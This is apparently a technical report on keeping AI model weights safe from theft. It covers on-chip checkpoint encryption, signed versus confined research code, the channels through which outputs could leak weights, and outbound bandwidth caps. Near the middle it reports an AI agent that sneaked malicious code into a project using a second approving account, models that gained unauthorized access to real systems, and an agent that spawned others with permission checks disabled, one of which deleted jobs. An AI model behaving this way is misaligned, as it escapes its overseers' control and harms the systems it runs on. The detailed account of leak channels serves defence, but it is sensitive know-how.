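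1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operator binaries, which are compiled programs for steps such as matrix multiplication. The owner also computes an authentication code over the binaries in their intended order.
2. The host copies the ciphertext to the NPU and fills a queue with tasks. Each task points to the address of a binary.
3. The host sends the list of addresses to the data's owner, who returns an authentication code for it.
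4. When the host asks the NPU to run the model, the NPU first removes the host's access to the model, the data and the queue.
5. The NPU checks the addresses in the queue against the data owner's code. It then decrypts the binaries and checks their order against the model owner's code.
6. If everything matches, it decrypts the weights and runs the tasks.
7. It encrypts the result with the data owner's key and only then lets the host read it.

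Steps 4 to 7 follow the order in the SL5 rule. The checks in step 5 stop a hostile host from adding a task that copies the weights out or pointing a task at a different program.

Inference took less than 0.1% longer for the Llama models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. For a model with 125 million parameters, it took 16% longer with a 50-token input and 0.9% longer with about 2,000 tokens. Loading that small model took 50–71% longer. Dhar and colleagues report no measurable difference in loading time for the Llama models, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Even at the cipher's top speed, decrypting an 8-billion-parameter model should add about 2.6 seconds to a 26-second load.

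They didn't measure training, and training would make step 5 harder. Someone has to approve the sequence of operations. If the training program approves its own sequence, malicious research code will pass the check. If a reviewer approves it, the lab again has to vet every change, though the part to review is smaller and more uniform. A run repeats much the same operations at every training step, so one approval could last until somebody changes the model or the optimizer. Researchers who use PyTorch interactively, one operation at a time, would have no fixed sequence to approve.

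### Training without trusting the host

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier prototype that did run training this way. The prototype adds encryption engines to the IPU, an AI chip made by Graphcore. The engines take up less than 1% of the chip and handle 32 GB/s, as fast as the chip's PCIe connection. In tests on a development board, confidential training was less than 5% slower than normal training.

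The IPU suits checkpoints well because its compiler plans all data movement in advance. The compiled program contains a single output stream for saving all the weights and a single input stream for restoring them. The host can't insert a copy operation because it doesn't control the program once it is running.

The design protects the weights from the machine's operator, but it relies on the training script being trustworthy. A malicious script could still write the weights to an output. Where several parties contribute data, Vaswani and colleagues suggest that each party review the script and compile it to confirm that they all get the same program. The prototype also left the links between chips unencrypted, and each chip has only about 900 MB of memory, so the 14 TB example would need more than 15,000 chips.

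*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI in the cloud, is still built on the CPU's protected environments.

### What on-chip checkpoint encryption would need

None of these systems encrypts a large, sharded training checkpoint on the chip. To do so, an accelerator would need a key that the host can't read, a fast cipher, and a way to load the checkpoint onto a different number of chips.

| | NVIDIA B200 | Ascend-CC | Graphcore prototype |
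|---|---|---|---|
| Works without trusting the host's processor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption speed per chip | About 10 GB/s, limited by the host's processor | 1.6 to 6.1 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| Time for a rank's 28 GB | 2.8 s | 4.6 to 17.5 s | 0.9 s, if one direction gets the full speed |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Measured with training | Yes | No | Yes |

The Ascend NPU stores the owners' keys in a security module on the chip, as SC-28(3) requires. NVIDIA's GPUs have a unique identity key burned into the hardware, but the driver in the VM also has the session keys that encrypt data. The GPUs' copy engines already have suitable AES hardware, but there is no documented way to give them a checkpoint key that the VM doesn't have.

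Ascend-CC's cipher runs on four general-purpose cores inside the NPU. It reached 6.1 GB/s on 1 KB pieces that fit in the cores' shared cache, but only about 1.6 GB/s on larger ones. Code that uses a format with 4 MiB chunks would have to pass each chunk to the cores in small pieces to maintain the higher speed.

Changing the host's access also takes time, which Dhar and colleagues measured at 2.47 microseconds per 4 KB page. At that rate, opening and then closing access to all 28 GB would take about 34 seconds, longer than the encryption. NVIDIA's GPUs avoid this delay by always blocking the host's access to their protected memory and sending only ciphertext to the staging buffer in host memory. An accelerator that did the same for checkpoints would achieve the rule's purpose, because the host would never have access to memory that contains plaintext.

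A lab could also write its own encryption program for an ordinary GPU, as Lee and colleagues did for their emulation. They had to split each message into parts because a GPU is fast only when it works in parallel, and the GCM tag has to be computed in sequence. A checkpoint of 3.3 million separate chunks is already split that way. Encrypting on the GPU would mean that the host's memory held the weights only in encrypted form. But research code could still access the key and the weights, as with any encryption that the training program runs. Without confidential mode, the operating system could also still read the GPU's memory through the driver.

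**Resharding.** When a run restarts on fewer hosts, the chunked format lets the host help without reading any tensor:

1. One accelerator decrypts the index and works out which chunks each accelerator needs.
2. It gives the host a list of chunk numbers, and the host delivers those chunks as ciphertext.
3. Each accelerator decrypts its chunks and discards the rows at either end that belong to a neighbor.

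The host can read only which chunks go where. Sending chunks this way works well when each rank needs a contiguous range of rows. If the new layout splits tensors by column, nearly every chunk contains data for several ranks, so it would be better for each accelerator to decrypt an equal share of the checkpoint and exchange the pieces over encrypted links. Between servers, NVIDIA's current GPUs would have to send those pieces through the VMs, where software could read them.

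### Combining approved operations

Encryption on the accelerator protects the weights only if the code running there doesn't leak them. In a Weight Enclave, the SL5 draft extends its signed-code rule to the individual operator binaries that run on accelerators. Signatures alone aren't enough, because a compromised host could arrange harmless operations into a harmful sequence. For example, if one approved operation copies a tensor and another exports a result that the host is allowed to read, running the two in the wrong order on the wrong addresses would export the weights.

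Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this, and suggest two. One is to check the sequence of tasks in firmware, as Ascend-CC does. The other is to allow only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one GPU program, and only once they have been verified not to leak data alone or together. Fused kernels need no help from the chip's maker, but somebody has to write and verify them, and researchers often change a model's operations.

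Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting who can reach weights by routing model development through interfaces that a lab can then harden. When weights are encrypted on the chip, the accelerator's command queue becomes one of those interfaces.

### Flaws and physical attacks

AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs have had security flaws of their own. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers and reviews on these flaws, several from 2025 and 2026. Manufacturers have to fix them with firmware and microcode updates, so a lab that relies on these VMs has to install updates quickly and stop releasing keys to machines that don't have them. Designs that don't rely on the CPU for protection avoid these flaws, but they put more trust in the accelerator's firmware, which fewer outsiders have examined.

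Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's design encrypted the main commands and data on most of the paths they could inspect. It left some details about the commands unencrypted, and the timing of transfers could reveal how large they were. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA. The most important path for model weights runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so they could only infer how it protects the data. A lab that defends against states would want NVIDIA to let the lab's reviewers inspect that code.

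Commercial designs also don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. Encryption can't protect the weights from such probing while the chip computes with them, because they have to be in plaintext then. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection for the compute cores and memory, possibly including a response that erases sensitive data. It also calls for labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

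According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation and code checks in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the CPU's protected environment, so they don't meet the SL5 rule. New hardware security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to negotiate with chipmakers while they are still designing the chips. Until then, a confidential VM with an isolated writer is the closest the lab can get to meeting the rule with NVIDIA's hardware.

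## What research code still needs to read, and what it could leak

Researchers who can't read a model's weights still have to know how its training is going. For most tasks, a few numbers about the weights or a fixed operation on them would be enough. The hard cases are research into how the model works internally and instabilities that appear only at full scale.

### Why research code reads weights today

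| Task | What could replace raw access | What researchers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Logging norms during a run | An aggregate, one number per tensor | Almost nothing |
| Debugging a run that diverges | Aggregates, and tests on a smaller stand-in model | The freedom to look at any value on a hunch |
| Merging or editing models | A vetted operation that takes checkpoint names and settings | New methods, until someone vets them |
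| Evaluation | An interface that accepts questions and returns answers | Tests that change the model or read its internal values |
| Interpretability (research into how a model works internally) | Methods developed on a smaller model, then vetted | Quick exploration of the large model |
| Export for inference | A vetted converter | Quick support for new formats |

The **norm** of a tensor is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(Σ wᵢ²). Researchers log norms because a sudden jump can be an early sign that a run is diverging (its error is rising instead of falling). A thousand norms take 4 kB per training step. But trusted code has to decide which entries go into each norm, because the norm of a single weight is its absolute value, which reveals everything but the sign.

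**Debugging.** When invalid numbers appear in a run, counting them in each tensor usually shows which layer produced them first. Other bugs appear only as patterns in certain rows, and a researcher finds them by printing values until something looks odd. A small model reproduces many of these bugs, but not all. For the rest, a lab could let a few vetted engineers look at raw values with a second person's approval. In a Weight Enclave, they would need signed inspection tools because the SL5 draft rules out interactive debuggers there.

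**Merging and export.** To average several checkpoints, a researcher only has to supply each one's name and coefficient. A trusted process can do the arithmetic and save the result encrypted. The merged model should have access rules at least as strict as those of the most restricted model that went into it. Conversion for inference works the same way.

**Evaluation.** Most evaluations use only the model's answers, which also need some protection. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect because a rival could use them to train its own model.

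**Interpretability.** Many methods study activations, the intermediate values a model calculates from an input. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,384 values of 16 bits for every token (a word or part of one). That is 3.3 MB per token, or 3.3 TB for a million tokens, which is more than the weights take up. Activations also need the same protection as weights, because someone with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate that layer's weights. The analysis therefore has to run next to the model. Researchers can develop a method on a small model first, but they can't experiment as quickly on the large one, which may behave in ways the small one doesn't.

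### Signed code or confined code

The SL5 draft addresses the problem of research code by allowing only tested and signed code near the weights. The alternative is to let unvetted code direct training but keep the weights away from it, for example by giving it only references to arrays that other processes hold.

The signed-code rule puts the larger burden on researchers. They have to try each change on a less sensitive model, submit it for review and wait. If a review takes a day, finding a bug that needs ten attempts takes ten days instead of an afternoon. If a cluster of 16,384 GPUs stands idle for one of those days, the lab loses 393,000 GPU-hours. Under the alternative, a researcher can start a new experiment immediately, as long as it uses operations that the trusted workers already support. New GPU kernels would still need a review, and researchers could no longer print tensors.

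The size of the trusted code base is harder to compare. With signed code, it includes the whole training program and every package the program imports, and it changes with each experiment. With confined code, it consists of the workers, the compiler, the GPU driver, the checkpoint writer and the rules for outputs. This is also a lot of software, but it changes little between experiments, so reviewers can spend months checking it.

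Reviewers will miss things under either approach. Malicious code that gets signed runs with full access to the current weights. If the trusted workers have a flaw, an attacker can use unvetted programs to search for it as many times as they like. The signed-code rule is stronger on this point because an attacker who has to get code signed has fewer attempts, and each one leaves a copy of the code in the lab's records.

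*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a company document, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent hid the code in a real bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. A lab's reviewers should expect similar attempts.

Confinement tends to fail through setup mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which the company's models reached the internet through a third party's misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In another case, described on ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start others with their permission checks turned off,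 and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic had no monitoring on the agents, so it learned of them only from the deletion.

A lab could combine the two approaches by running an unvetted control program outside a Weight Enclave and having it send requests to signed workers inside. The SL5 draft allows unreviewed code outside the enclave and lets systems there call interfaces inside it. The draft doesn't describe such a control program, but its rules seem to allow one that chooses only from signed operations. Researchers could then change an experiment's settings and sequence of steps without a review. The workers would still have to block harmful combinations of approved operations, which current accelerators can't do by themselves.

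### What permitted outputs could carry

Any output that malicious code can influence may carry more information than it is supposed to. If the checkpoint writer is isolated and there are no outside connections, permitted outputs are the main way left for research code to leak the current weights. A lab can't block all of them, since researchers need some output, but it can greatly reduce how much data they can carry.

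**Custom objects.** A limit of 10 MB per rank on objects other than tensors sounds strict, but with 504 ranks and about 100 saves a day it allows roughly 500 GB a day. Four days of that would hold all 2 TB of weights. The writer encrypts these objects, so the danger is in who gets them back later, such as another team that resumes from the checkpoint or an engineer who attaches them to a bug report. The writer can reduce this danger in several ways:

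- It stores ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and the step number, in a fixed schema: named fields, each with a type and a permitted range.
- It limits the remaining bytes per run instead of per rank. Most runs should need only a few megabytes.
- It stores them separately from the tensors, under their own key, and returns them only to the run that saved them unless someone approves an exception.

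Separate storage also helps honest engineers, who can check which documents a run has already used without a key to the weights.

**Metrics and logs.** How much data a log can leak depends mostly on its format. A run that takes a step every ten seconds and reports 1,000 four-byte numbers each time logs 35 MB a day, so leaking 2 TB would take 158 years. If each of the 504 ranks may instead write 1 MB of free text a minute, the logs could leak 2 TB in less than three days. Replacing free text with fixed fields therefore reduces potential leaks more than any filter that looks for suspicious text. The lab can also round the numbers and have trusted code calculate the most important ones. Researchers would lose long error messages, which are often the quickest way to find a bug. A lab could allow a limited amount of such text per day, or let people read it only on machines inside the protected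 network.

**File sizes and timing.** Encryption hides what a file contains but not how long it is or when it appeared. If research code decides how much to save and when, its choices can convey something to a person who can only list the files. The writer can prevent most of this:

- It accepts only tensors that match the run's approved description, which fixes their total size.
- It pads the other data to a constant length.
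- It doesn't compress anything, because the length of compressed data depends on its contents.
- It saves on a schedule that the lab sets, and rejects most extra requests.

These last channels are far too slow to leak a model. Even at 100 bytes per save, leaking 2 TB would take more than 500,000 years. But a data key is only 32 bytes and would fit in a single save, so keeping keys out of research code matters more than closing every slow channel.

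### The cap on outbound bandwidth

Thiergart and colleagues also require hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Attackers who take over a computer can switch off a limit in its software, but a separate device on the outgoing line keeps working even if they control every machine inside the enclave and no alarm goes off. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so code and training data can arrive at full speed. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and their draft says a lab needs other controls where it isn't.

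The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists it as an open question. At an illustrative 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), with eight bits to a byte, the weights would take:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days

That may be long enough for a lab to notice the theft, but a thief could compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that an attacker could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, though their main tests used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much difference this would make.

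| What leaves | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 0.01 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 130 days | 3.5 years | 355 years |
| BF16 weights | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 185 days | 51 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days |
| One day of the 1,000 metrics | 35 MB | 28 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 7.7 hours |

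With a cap of 0.01 Mbit/s, a thief would need half a year to get the weights out even with the strongest compression, and the metrics would still fit. But the cap would hardly suit a lab that uses its models as researchers, as the draft expects. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second, at four bytes each, produces 0.0016 Mbit/s, so the low cap would be enough for six such agents and a 10 Mbit/s cap for about 6,000. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less: removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. The hardest question about the cap is probably whether these measures would leave enough bandwidth for thousands of agents.

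The time needed to steal the weights also depends on how many enclaves hold them. If a lab keeps the same model in three enclaves, each with its own 10 Mbit/s line, an attacker who has broken into all three can send a third of the weights through each and finish in about six days.

Checkpoints are far too large for any of these caps. Saving 14 TB every 14 minutes takes about 133,000 Mbit/s, more than 13,000 times the illustrative cap. Checkpoint storage therefore has to be inside the enclave, along with any replicas in other hosts' memory. Inference workers in reinforcement learning must also be inside if they need new weights after every step. A setup like the earlier one, in which a trainer sends updates to outside clusters through a shared storage bucket, would not fit within the caps.

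A lab also needs copies in a second building, in case of a fire. The draft requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, such as hand-carried drives. A daily checkpoint would fit on a few drives, and the lab would lose at most about a day of training if the first building burned down. The drives bypass the cap, so the lab has to control who can take one out and make sure the key never travels with it. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange updates once a day on such media. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

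Inspecting traffic at the boundary can't replace the cap. The NIST control behind this rule lists format checks and traffic profiling among the ways to stop data from leaving. These work for metrics with a fixed schema, but a device inspecting outgoing traffic can't tell an encrypted file of settings from an encrypted copy of the model. Giving the device the key would create another target for attackers. A lab should therefore let no checkpoint ciphertext cross the network boundary. The writer can enforce this by having credentials only for storage inside the enclave and by never returning ciphertext to research code. If the writer fails, the cap still limits how much data can leak.

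### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has described its limits on access and outgoing data in several documents. One of them, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), covers the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also requires signed code changes in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure.

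The same document describes "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth, which Anthropic considers more experimental than its other measures. It expects to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. Anthropic said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

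Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls for weights, including the bandwidth limits, the second person's approval and a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. It gives no figure for the bandwidth limits. It also states that the protections aren't designed to stop capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. That group presumably includes researchers who run training jobs, so the controls aren't meant to stop them from copying weights with their own code. The company's August 2026 report again lists ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how complete the bandwidth limits are.

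None of these lists mentions keeping checkpoint saving and loading out of research code. The closest idea appears in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety plans. In February 2026, the company was considering a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through programming interfaces instead of raw weights. It was also considering a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of model development. In April, Anthropic instead chose a small-scale mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

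The mock-up may still provide evidence on how much isolation slows researchers down. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure lost productivity, though it published no results. It also planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon, but announced no such plan for training.
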